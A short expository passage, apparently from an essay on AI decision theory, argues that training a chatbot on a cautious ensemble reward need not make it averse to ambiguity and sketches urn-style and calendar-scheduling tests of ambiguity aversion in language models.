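Training a policy on a cautious reward does not necessarily make the policy cautious in its own decisions. For example, a chatbot trained on the minimum score from five reward models learns to write responses that all five models score highly, but it may not be cautious about unknown odds when it later manages a calendar.

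*Sparks of Rationality* measures that second attitude more directly with urn tests, in which most of the language models chose known odds almost every time. In a test closer to the employee's case, a model would read descriptions of Want and Pressure and choose among the three calendar options. Every prompt would give Want a probability of 0.7, described as reliable in some prompts and as a guess in others. If the model moved all the meetings when the figure was reliable and offered the slots when it was a guess, it would show ambiguity aversion in a decision about someone's preferences.
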